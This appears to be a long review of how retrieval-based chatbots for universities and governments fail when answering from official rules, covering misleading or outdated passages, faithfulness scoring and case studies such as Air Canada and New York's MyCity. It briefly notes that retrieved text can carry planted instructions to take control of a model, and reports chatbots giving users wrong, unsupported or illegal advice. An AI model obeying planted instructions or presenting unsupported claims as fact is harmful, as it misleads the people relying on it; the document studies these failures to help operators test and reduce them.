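Abstain-R1, another model with 3 billion parameters, was trained with rewards to answer "I don't know" and state what is missing. It correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Much of this came from its prompt, since the untrained model with the same prompt declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. Training therefore raised correct refusals by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning step had the same refusal rate and attempted more of the answerable questions, with no such training.

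The kind of training also seems to matter. Muhamed and colleagues found that, at every size, versions of the open model OLMo-2 trained on preferred and rejected answers refused more accurately than those trained only on examples. Even the best refused correctly in only 19.3% of cases.

Teaching a model to read confusing passages may work better than teaching it to refuse. Kachuee and colleagues trained a Llama model partly on pairs of passages, the second a copy of the first with names, places or dates changed. They also trained it to plan its reasoning before answering. On one set of web questions, wrong answers fell from 24.9% to 22.9% and refusals from 16.0% to 15.1%, so the model became more accurate without refusing more often. The gain is small, but the altered copies closely resemble documents in which different programmes have nearly identical rules.

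An institution that rents a model can seldom train it in these ways, but it can test several models on its own documents before choosing one. A good way to create unanswerable questions is to take real questions and remove the passages that answer them. Similar rules from other programmes should stay in the document store, because they can lead the chatbot to answer when it should decline. The test also needs far more than 18 questions. If a chatbot wrongly answers 2 out of 18, its true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 33%. With 10 out of 100, the range narrows to about 6–17%.

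## Errors that remain when relevant documents are retrieved

A university's chatbot can retrieve a passage on the right subject and still give a student a wrong answer. Sometimes the passage is wrong, because someone mistyped a number or the university has since changed the rule. In other cases the passage is correct, but the model adds something to it or leaves something out. Comparing the answer with the passage can reveal an addition but not an error in the passage, because an answer copied from a wrong passage will match it.

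### One altered passage

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how small models cope with wrong passages. The test, GRAB-RAG, has 1,000 questions about Wikipedia, half of them mostly about a single fact and half requiring linked facts from two articles. The models saw each question with five passages, in up to four versions:

- Supportive: all five places hold a passage with the answer, repeated where necessary.
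- Degraded: three hold such a passage, and two hold related text without the answer.
- Missing: all five hold related text without the answer.
- Misleading: one holds a passage altered to support a wrong answer, and four hold related text without the answer.

Software altered passages by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind. For a question about Mount Etna, it changed the date in "Last eruption 16 March 2017" to "16 March 1997". This worked for 532 of the questions.

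Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five policies. The first policy only told the model to use the context. The second added a rule to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and the third also asked the model to reason step by step about whether it did. The last two policies, a conflict check and an entailment check, kept the abstention rule and added a second call in which the model answered from memory. In the conflict check, the software declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. In the entailment check, a separate small model compared each passage with the answer from memory, and the software declined to answer if any passage contradicted it. If the model had no confident answer from memory, both checks kept the answer based on the passages.

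| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for declining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention rule | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Rule and reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column shows the share of questions a model declined under each of the other policies, out of those it answered correctly with supportive passages under the abstention rule. The models answered nearly as often with degraded passages as with supportive ones, except under the entailment check, where the answer rate fell to 41.3%.

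Under the abstention rule, a model should answer only if the passages contain enough information. This worked very well when the evidence was missing. No model answered more than 1% of those questions on either set (the paper's introduction gives a looser limit of 3%). A single altered passage raised the average share of questions answered to 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. An altered passage still contains enough information to answer, so more reasoning about whether the information was sufficient helped little.

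The average combines very different results from the two halves of the test. Under the abstention rule, the models answered 63% of the misleading single-fact questions but only 20% of those that linked two facts. Setiawan suggests that an altered name often breaks the link between two articles, and that a model may notice the break. A question about a deadline usually involves a single fact, so the 63% figure is more relevant for a university.

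The second call made the models safer, but few operators would accept it because the conflict check threw away half of the correct answers. It would probably do worse with local rules. If the model has no answer from memory for a university's deadline, the check has nothing to compare a wrong answer with and keeps it. One model had no answer from memory for 95% of the two-fact questions, and there the check lowered the rate only from 13.6% to 13.0%. If the model instead guesses "12 months" from what is common elsewhere, the check can reject a correct "18 months". Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not for deployment.

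### Larger models

GRAB-RAG did not include frontier models, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on 2,250 questions with context that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models answered 76–79%. Part of that gap may arise because text altered by one model misleads other models less. Instructing Gemini to override the context when it conflicts with established facts raised its score to 73.5%. Having it write out the context's answer and its own, then compare them, raised the score to 78.1%. But the comparison gave no clear improvement on passages with shifted dates (71.3% against 68.8%), and students ask about dates more than anything else.

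*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports that one outdated document led GPT-5.5 to change 74 of 83 medical answers it had got right without documents. This was a stress test, and the prompt may have told the model to follow the document. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abandoned correct knowledge in 56.8% of cases when all the context was wrong. The rate was 37.8% with clean context, so the wrong passages explain only part of the 56.8%.

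*IRB* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that frontier models are "highly reliable readers" and prefer their own correct knowledge after a bad search. However, the bad searches in *IRB* failed to return all the right documents, which is closer to GRAB-RAG's missing condition than to its misleading one.

All of this concerns public facts. A stronger model may be no better at spotting a wrong deadline for a single degree programme, because it is unlikely to have learned the correct one in training.

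### True passages about the wrong case

A passage can also mislead without containing any error. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisleadQA* with 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on 1 January 2015. One version of the context gave a true figure for a different year, place or namesake. Another falsely stated that the same figure applied to the case in the question. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and, for each model, counted only the questions it answered correctly with no context.

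| Context in the prompt | Chose the wrong figure |
|---|---|
| True, but about another case | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True about another case, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

One weak model accounts for much of the first figure, and the other five average 20.6%. The third row suggests that, for a university with forty near-identical English rules, including the wrong rules in the prompt does almost no harm if the right one is there too. But the test questions always named the year and place, whereas students often leave out their programme.

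When the prompt contained both a correct and a false passage, the models chose the wrong figure 38.1% of the time if the false passage came first and 3.9% if the correct one did. Putting regulations ahead of help pages in the prompt may therefore protect students from an error on a help page. However, both passages came after the question in this test, and many chatbots put the question last, so the effect may be different for them.

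Wang, Chu and colleagues also told the models to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain. When the models had only the true passage about another case, wrong choices fell to 15.1% and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. A chatbot restricted to supplied documents should abstain here, although the researchers treat the abstentions partly as a drawback because the models knew the answers. The drawback for a restricted chatbot is that accuracy with the correct passage alone fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

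### Superseded rules

A retrieved regulation may be outdated, and its wording may not show it. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed. In medicine, an outdated document with its year in the header led Llama 3.1 8B to abandon 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B to abandon 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Restricted chatbots are given a very similar instruction.

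Adding dates was often not enough to stop models from relying on outdated guidance. Another test presented the same old guidance twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a later date. Two models with about 70 billion parameters switched to the new answer in only 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

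Labelling the 2022 physics regulation "applied to new students until March 2026" is therefore likely to help more than labelling it "2022". The model can apply this label only if the prompt also states today's date and which version of the regulation the student is under. Filtering documents by validity before the search is safer still.

Sometimes the search finds the old document but misses the one that replaced it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a question about a software vulnerability. The note announcing the fix used different words from the question, so it ranked 420th among 2,300 documents, and the system answered that the vulnerability was still unfixed. The same problem occurs at a university when a short resolution amends "article V.1" without mentioning English.

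Even when the system retrieves every amendment, the model must still combine them. In an example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), the required grade of concrete for a station depends on three documents, issued in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The 2024 document changes the grade for the station box but leaves some retaining walls at the old grade. Staff can avoid this problem by uploading a consolidated text instead of the original and its amendments.

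A rule that has not yet taken effect can cause the same confusion. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a building-regulations chatbot without attacking it. In the two larger document collections, the chatbot presented a future provision as current in response to one in five questions about timing. One of these answers cited the right 2026 booklet but left out the date the rule takes effect. The chatbot did correctly answer questions that asked directly whether a provision was in force.

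### Pages that contradict each other

Retrieved documents can contradict each other. For example, the physics regulation might give 18 months and an old help page 12. Such contradictions are common on the open web. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, while Setiawan cites a figure of about 25% for retrieved contexts. A store of official documents should have fewer contradictions, but a crawl of every departmental website could have nearly as many as the open web.

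When retrieved passages contradict each other, models usually don't mention it. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 309 questions with conflicting passages, based on real company queries. GPT-4.1 pointed out the conflict in 18.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.9%, and DeepSeek-R1, the best, in 44.3%. All 13 did better on questions whose prompts included rules for handling conflicts, and such a rule takes only one line to add. The rules were not assigned at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the improvement.

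The rule should also specify how to handle the conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) matches the response to the type of disagreement. When sources give different numbers of visitors to the International Space Station because some are older, a good answer labels the old and new figures instead of presenting them as a dispute. For the English deadline, the chatbot should give the regulation's 18 months and mention that a help page still lists 12 months. If two current regulations disagree, it should quote both and send the student to the graduate office.

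An operator can also look for conflicts before the model answers. Embeddings are poor at detecting them. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictions and paraphrases of the same fact overlapped in a small embedding model and separated only partly in a larger one. *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a small trained classifier first, calls a language model only for selected cases, and reports 90.8% accuracy at 62% lower cost. For a stable set of regulations, it makes more sense to check for contradictions once, when staff upload a document, and correct the page.

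Retrieved text can also contain instructions planted to take control of the model. This risk grows with the number of people who can write to the document store.

### Answers that go beyond a correct passage

Even with one current, correct passage, a model can write something that the passage does not support. The examples in this table are invented:

| Error | Retrieved text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
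| Inferring a procedure | Students prove proficiency with a test certificate. | Upload your certificate to the student portal. |
| Filling in a date | Master's students have 18 months. | Your deadline is 1 September 2027. |
| Merging two rules | Physics allows 18 months. Computer science requires 80 points in the test. | Physics students need 80 points within 18 months. |
| Dropping an exception | Master's students have 18 months. Holders of a degree taught in English are exempt. | Master's students have 18 months. |

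The model mentions the portal because many universities have one, which makes it a reasonable guess. The model could legitimately calculate the date only if the student gave a start date and the regulation specifies when the 18 months begin. If either is missing, the model has relied on an assumption and presented the result as a precise deadline.

An answer that merges two rules is harder to catch because each half has a source, so a link to either regulation would look convincing. An answer that omits an exception is harder still to catch because every word of it is in the passage. The building-regulations chatbot made this kind of error when it left out the date the new rule takes effect.

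Chatbots seem more likely to add material from outside the documents when search results are noisy. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared systems that answer questions from scientific papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers but scored very low on faithfulness, because they drew mostly on what they had learned in training. They lacked the controls used in the other pipelines, which declined to answer when the retrieved text did not contain the answer. The official scores still favoured the two models. An operator who chooses a model by the general quality of its answers could therefore choose one that is worse at staying within the documents.

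### What a citation shows

A link after a sentence shows where the claim might come from, but the linked page may not support it, so the student has to open the page to check.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines citation precision as the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall as the share of claims that have a citation. If an answer makes four claims and cites a source for three of them, and two of those sources support their claims, precision is 2/3 and recall is 3/4. Recall counts citations whether or not they support the claim, so a chatbot can reach 100% by adding a link to every sentence.

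A model may also draw a claim from memory and cite a source that happens to support it. Abbas and colleagues call such a citation correct but not faithful. They altered passages and estimated how often models answered from memory instead, which depended on how wrong the altered passage looked. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when they moved a year by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. A model is therefore most likely to repeat small errors in a document, such as 2026 for 2025.

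*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents from the companies' own databases. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Stanford HAI, a research institute involved in the study, noted that providers had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations without hard evidence. Such a promise could be true in the narrow sense that every cited case exists.

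Those figures describe products from 2024. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study because the researchers had used its Ask Practical Law AI for work it was not meant for. The researchers added the company's main research tool on 30 May 2024, and a journal published the study in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products appear to have changed since. The study is still good evidence that professional documents and links do not prevent errors, but it is weak evidence of how often today's versions make them.

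### Testing an answer claim by claim

To check an answer automatically, software can have a language model split it into single claims and test each against the retrieved passages. Miao and colleagues use the standard formula for faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose the passages contain the physics deadline and a list of accepted tests that includes TOEFL, and the chatbot's answer makes four claims:

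| Claim | In the passages? |
|---|---|
| Physics master's students have 18 months. | Yes |
| The period starts on the day of enrolment. | No |
| The programme accepts TOEFL. | Yes |
| Students send the certificate by email. | No |

The faithfulness score is 2/4, or 0.5. On Miao and colleagues' questions with noisy search results, the 13 models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 64% to 77%, so even the best model made unsupported claims fairly often.

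The score gives every claim equal weight. An answer with nine harmless supported claims and one invented deadline gets a high score of 0.9, even though the deadline could make a student lose their place. For a live chatbot, the list of failed claims is more useful than the score. The software can delete the sentences that contain those claims, ask for a new answer, or decline to answer if the failed claim is the one the student needs.

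Faithfulness also does not account for omissions, so the answer that dropped the exemption for degrees taught in English scores 1. Miao and colleagues therefore also measure coverage, the share of the relevant content in the passages that reaches the answer. Core claims count for 70% of the score and supplementary ones for 30%. If the deadline and the exemption are core, the list of tests is supplementary, and the answer gives only the deadline, its coverage is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. The models averaged 56–69% coverage. However, a model has to decide which claims matter, and it may overlook the same exception as the model that wrote the answer.

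### How reliable a second model is

The judge in these checks is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Miao and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 88% of 150 samples. Ahmed and colleagues' judge, which only had to decide whether an answer was current, outdated or unclear, was right on 92.5% of 200 samples.

Accuracy of 88% is respectable for comparing models but rather poor for screening live answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge is right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims. It flags 44 of the 50 unsupported claims, but also 114 of the 950 supported ones, so 72% of the claims it flags are supported. If each sound answer contains five claims and the judge's errors are independent, a chatbot that declined to answer whenever the judge flagged a claim would withhold 47% of its sound answers.

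A judge also needs to see the full passages. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) initially reported that sources supported only 18.9% of an ordinary RAG system's cited claims, but the software had cut short the passages it showed to the judge. With complete passages, the same judge changed 57 of its 132 verdicts, and the totals imply that support rose to about 54%. An operator should read a sample of rejected claims before trusting any such score.

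Checking an answer's claims against the retrieved passages adds little cost. In the factory-manual test by Hamilton and colleagues, a question with retrieved passages cost about $0.0045. One more call that includes the same passages and checks all the claims together would cost roughly the same, or $45 for 10,000 questions. Checking five claims per answer in separate calls would cost about $225 for the same 10,000 questions. The delay matters more, because the student must either wait for the check to finish or see an answer that the software may withdraw.

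A plain search of the cited passage for the answer's numbers, dates and course codes takes almost no computation and can come first. It is then sensible to use the judge only on answers about deadlines, fees and requirements, and to have staff review the ones it rejects.

### Answering by quotation

The chatbot can avoid much of this checking by quoting the documents instead of paraphrasing them. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed, from six models' answers to 839 questions, that models that copied more from the context made fewer unsupported statements. They measured copying as the share of an answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments.

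They then tried three prompting methods. In the first, the model only selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. The second also allows short transitions between them. In the third, one model call writes an answer, another comments on its copying, accuracy, relevance and fluency, and the first revises it until the result is good enough. The table compares these methods with a prompt that asks for ordinary answers with citations. Faithfulness is the average of two automatic scores over three datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower usually means more fluent.

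| Method | Faithfulness, Qwen2.5 72B | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3 | Perplexity, Qwen2.5 72B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 81.6 | 74.6 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
| Sentences in order | 91.7 | 91.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 |
| Sentences with transitions | 86.8 | 80.5 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| Repeated revision | 90.5 | 88.9 | 22.7 | 26.1 |

Answers made only of quotations were the most faithful but read less smoothly. Allowing the model to write transitions between quotations lowered faithfulness by five to ten points, even though it was not supposed to add facts in them. Repeated revision gave the best balance of faithfulness and readability, but it requires several model calls for each answer.

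Sentences copied from the passages should score close to 100, but on one dataset the first method scored only about 76 on one of the two automatic measures. Either the models did not copy exactly or the scorer rejected text that was in the source. An operator can check quotations without such a scorer by using ordinary software to search the passages for each quoted sentence and reject any that isn't there word for word.

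Long and colleagues also trained models to prefer answers that copy more from the context, using 365 examples. On questions whose context contradicts common knowledge, a Llama model trained this way gave the context's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a rival method that used 18,000 examples. A restricted chatbot should follow its documents this closely, but it would then also be more likely to repeat errors in them, such as a mistyped deadline.

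Quotation doesn't prevent omissions, because a model can quote a deadline and skip the exemption two lines below. For deadlines and requirements, the software, rather than the model, can insert the complete article containing the rule, along with the programme's name and the rule's start and end dates. The model then only chooses the article and explains it in a sentence or two. If the explanation gives a doctoral student the master's deadline, the student can see the right one in the text underneath.

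## What university and government chatbots show

Two universities have published detailed measurements of chatbots that answer from their own rules, and they disagree about which stage fails. Kuratomi and colleagues, at the University of São Paulo (USP), mainly blame the search. Bilgin, Gül and Akgün (2026), at Bursa Technical University in Turkey, report in *A Multi-Agent RAG Architecture for University Information Management* that the search was almost perfect but the retrieved text mostly did not support the answers. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers measured performance. Chatbots run by an airline and by governments have had much more publicity, but their operators have disclosed far less about how they work.

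### How often the São Paulo search found the rule

Kuratomi and colleagues collected 866 USP documents from January 2023 to May 2024. They tried chunks of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 characters, with a 10% overlap on each side. The smallest size produced 4,780 chunks averaging 236 words.

GPT-4 wrote the test questions. Given a random 2,000-character chunk, it returned a question, an answer and the words that contained the answer. People then checked that no other chunk could answer the same question. This produced 592 questions. They shared a lot of vocabulary with the documents, which makes search unrealistically easy, so the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase each question in wording as different as possible.

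They compared BM25, the standard keyword search, with four small multilingual embedding models. The share of questions for which the right chunk was among the first five results, in percent, was:

| Search method | Original, 2,000 | Original, 4,000 | Original, 8,000 | Paraphrased, 2,000 | Paraphrased, 4,000 | Paraphrased, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 40 | 19 | 11 | 27 | 13 | 11 |
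| Mpnet | 36 | 19 | 12 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Distiluse v1 | 36 | 22 | 16 | 27 | 17 | 13 |
| Distiluse v2 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| BM25 | 51 | 54 | 57 | 30 | 32 | 37 |

Once the questions no longer copied the documents' words, BM25 lost its lead over the best embedding model on the smallest chunks but stayed well ahead on larger ones, mostly because the embedding models did so badly there.

Kuratomi and colleagues suggest that longer texts may be harder to encode. A more specific likely cause is truncation, because all four embedding models, as distributed, process only the first 128 tokens of a text. A 2,000-character chunk of Portuguese has roughly 350 tokens, so its embedding would represent only about the first third of the chunk. For an 8,000-character chunk, it would represent about the first eighth. MiniLM's scores on the original questions, 40, 19 and 11, fall about as fast as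 expected if the search could find only answers near the start of a chunk. The researchers may have raised the limit, but their paper doesn't mention doing so.

BM25 has no such limit on input length. Its scores rise with chunk size, probably because five large chunks cover more of the collection than five small ones. Many current embedding models accept thousands of tokens, so the 30% in this study is a poor guide to how well a university's search would work today.

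### Scores with and without the right chunk

To test the answers, the researchers gave four language models the first three, five or eight results from Mpnet. GPT-4 rated each answer as totally correct, mostly correct or incorrect, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 did best, scoring 22 overall, 54 when the prompt contained the right chunk, and 14 with no documents.

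The 22 comes from prompts with eight chunks and the 54 from prompts with three. With five chunks, the scores were 21.0 overall and 52.0 with the right chunk, which was in the prompt for 178 of the 592 questions. That is 30%, the same as Mpnet's result on the paraphrased questions, so the answer test probably used those. (The paper gives a count of 194 for three chunks. That can't be right if the counts come from the same search, because the first three results are part of the first five.)

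The five-chunk figures also determine GPT-3.5's average score on the other 414 questions, where the right chunk was missing:

$$\frac{592\times 21.03-178\times 51.96}{414}\approx 7.7$$

The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | All questions | Right chunk in prompt | Right chunk missing (calculated) | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6 | 43.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
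| Mixtral | 16.2 | 43.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Sabiá-2 | 18.9 | 47.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

GPT-3.5 scored 7.7 with five wrong chunks and 13.7 with none, which is weak evidence that wrong passages make answers worse. The lower score covers only the questions for which the search failed, and these may be harder than the full set of 592. The other three models show no clear drop.

A low score when the right chunk is missing might mean that the models declined to answer, as a restricted chatbot should. GPT-4 probably rated refusals as incorrect, just like invented rules, and the study doesn't report how often the models declined.

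The table also casts doubt on the conclusion that retrieval is the main problem. If the search had always succeeded, and the questions on which it failed were no harder than the rest, GPT-3.5 would have scored about 52 instead of 21. That gain of 31 points is smaller than the 48 points it would still have missed.

### The same answers scored 43 and 88

Those 48 points may not be real. The researchers also graded Llama 3's five-chunk answers by hand, using the same criteria as GPT-4 and only the questions for which the prompt contained the right chunk. They gave these answers 88.2, whereas GPT-4 had given them 43.0.

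Manual grading found answers that mixed Portuguese and English, skipped part of a question, or ignored the passages, and two that were blank. GPT-4 may have been too strict, perhaps because it marked down answers that differed from the reference answers, which it had written itself. The human grading could also have been lenient. The paper doesn't report how many people graded or whether they had seen GPT-4's ratings.

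The study's main finding depends on whether GPT-4 or the manual check scored the answers correctly. By GPT-4's scores, Llama 3 lost about 26 points to search failures and would lose another 57 even with a perfect search. If the manual score is right, and GPT-4's low ratings for the other questions are also right, search failures account for about 58 lost points and the model's own errors for only 12. Kuratomi and colleagues would then be correct to blame retrieval, but the evidence would be the manual check of one model, not the scores in their abstract.

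### Bursa's chatbot and its five test runs

The Bursa chatbot uses 97 regulations and other official documents totaling 465 pages. Software split them wherever it found "MADDE", the Turkish word for "article", so each of the 1,425 articles became a chunk. An OpenAI model embedded the chunks, and each search returned the three closest chunks. A second tool searched the university's website through Google. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and had to cite its sources.

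The prompt allowed the model to answer only after a tool had run successfully. Otherwise it had to reply that it had no information. This rule rarely stops the model from answering, because a similarity search nearly always returns something.

Bilgin and colleagues tested the chatbot in five runs with different settings and numbers of questions. Recall here means how much of the information needed for the answer was in the retrieved text.

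| Run | Questions | Recall | Faithfulness | "Answer correctness" | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 3 | 69 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 20 |
| 4 | 73 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 32 |

Recall averaged 0.94, but faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support, averaged only 0.19. If the scores are right, about four in five claims lacked support in the passages.

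The researchers offer three explanations. Three articles may contain the main answer but not the side details that the model adds from training. The regulations are in Turkish, while the scoring software works mainly in English. And the prompt calls for comprehensive answers, which contain more claims that can fail.

The explanation about side details is plausible, but adding details that the supplied documents don't support is still a grounding violation. Length is a weaker explanation, because faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported and the answers averaged only 105 to 153 tokens. The web search may also have contributed. If the judge was given only the three articles, it would have counted everything the model took from the university's website as unsupported.

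Bilgin and colleagues also read answers with unsupported claims and found real errors. The model inferred procedures that the article did not mention, supplied plausible dates when a document's dates were incomplete, and merged conditions from two articles into one.

Comparing an answer's embedding with that of the correct answer did not reliably expose unsupported claims. Many answers containing such claims had a similarity of 0.85 or more, since "May 25th" and "May 15th" have nearly the same embedding. The São Paulo results show the same weakness, as GPT-3.5's answers had an average similarity to the reference answers of 92.9 when the model was given the right chunk and 88.9 when it was given no documents.

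The Bursa study also has a problem with its automatic judges. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini marked each answer "yes" if the passages supported every claim in it and "no" otherwise. The paper describes accuracy as one minus the hallucination rate, so the "answer correctness" column is apparently the share of answers that passed. An answer that passes has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. If half of the answers passed, average faithfulness would have to be at least 0.50, but the reported scores are between 0.15 and 0.33. The two judges must have scored many answers inconsistently or been given different passages.

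Bilgin and colleagues take the higher figures as a sign that many answers were correct despite low faithfulness. But if the column measures support, the figures are not evidence that the answers were true.

### What 20 to 32 input tokens can contain

The 20 to 32 tokens in the last column of the Bursa table are hard to explain, because that is about the length of a student's question alone. The prompt should also contain articles, instructions, descriptions of the tools, examples and the conversation so far. Three average articles fill about one page, which is at least several hundred tokens.

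The counter may have recorded only the question. If so, the published cost of $0.000066 per question is too low, because it is based on these counts. Another 1,000 input tokens per question would add $0.00015 at GPT-4o-mini's list price, roughly tripling the cost. Even then, 10,000 questions would cost only two to three dollars.

Alternatively, the model may have written the measured answers without receiving the passages. That would explain the low faithfulness, because the model would have been answering questions about a Turkish university's rules from memory, and the study would have tested an unrestricted chatbot. A faulty counter seems more likely, since the average response time of 7.6 seconds included a search, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. A saved copy of one complete prompt would show whether the model received the passages.

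### Why the studies blame different stages

The São Paulo search succeeded only if it returned the one chunk from which GPT-4 had written the question, while the Bursa search succeeded if it returned any text with the needed information. The Bursa search also covered less than a third as many chunks, which were cut at article boundaries, and it used an embedding model that could process a whole article.

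Bursa's near-perfect recall may not measure the live search. Bilgin and colleagues say the evaluation relied "exclusively" on a hand-curated file of test cases. If that file also contained the passages, the recall would reflect the researchers' choice of passages.

The studies also used different methods to judge answers. If an answer gave the right deadline but added an invented instruction, a São Paulo grader might call it mostly correct after comparing it with a reference answer that contained only the deadline. The same answer would score 0.5 for faithfulness in the Bursa study. The São Paulo method could therefore miss many invented statements that the Bursa method counts.

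At Maastricht, a third university, Verşebeniuc and colleagues found problems in both retrieval and generation when they tested a chatbot for student project rules. They used the same scoring software as the Bursa team. Context recall was 42% and faithfulness 43% with GPT-3.5, and 41% and 32% with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Context precision with GPT-3.5 was 88%, so the search ranked relevant text highly, but its low recall meant it missed more than half of what the reference answers contained. Faithfulness was low even though the design included a checker that sent unsupported answers back to the model for another attempt.

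These studies can't show whether retrieval or generation fails more often at universities in general. An operator can check its own chatbot by saving the retrieved passages and the complete prompt for each test question. Staff can then read perhaps a hundred cases and note whether the prompt contained the needed rule and whether the answer followed it. Two people should grade some of the same answers to catch a gap like the one between 43 and 88 before anyone acts on the score.

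### What questions written from the documents hide

Generating test questions from the documents is quick and provides an answer for every question, but it leaves out many of the situations in which restricted chatbots fail.

The paraphrased São Paulo questions share fewer words with the documents, but they too came from a model that was given the official text. Students who have never seen the regulation may word their questions even less like it.

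The prompt also told GPT-4 to write self-contained questions, but real students often leave out their programme or refer back to an earlier question. The test therefore can't show whether the chatbot asks for missing details.

GPT-4 wrote each question from a chunk in the store, so every question had an answer there. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a chatbot declines when the store has no answer. The manual review also removed any question that two chunks could each answer. This makes scoring simpler, but it excludes cases where the store holds near-identical rules, old versions, or pages that contradict each other. The test also has no questions that need two documents.

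Kuratomi and colleagues acknowledge much of this and recommend adding questions from real users, questions that link several texts, and reviews by academic staff.

The Maastricht test with students was closer to real use. The 64 participants answered multiple-choice questions about scenarios, such as what happens to the grade of a student who missed the final examination because the bus left early. A chatbot has to find the rule on absence and apply it to that student's situation. The project coordinator had also supplied questions that students had asked, with the answers. Most universities have similar material in their advice offices' email, and it would make a better test than questions generated from regulations, provided that staff remove personal details first.

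The same survey shows that students also get rules wrong without a chatbot. Although 55% of the participants had read the project rules, only 7 of the 64 correctly understood how many meetings they could miss.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

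Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the correct rule on the airline's website, though its answer linked to that page. The answer could have been an old scripted reply that nobody had updated, or it could have come from a language model that misread the page or never received it. The tribunal's decision doesn't establish which, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

People often cite the case as an example of language model hallucination, but the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have used neither a GPT-class model nor retrieval. The case is important for deciding who has to pay for a wrong answer, but it provides almost no evidence about the reliability of the systems described here.

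### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. It said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, although New York had required shops to accept it since 2020.

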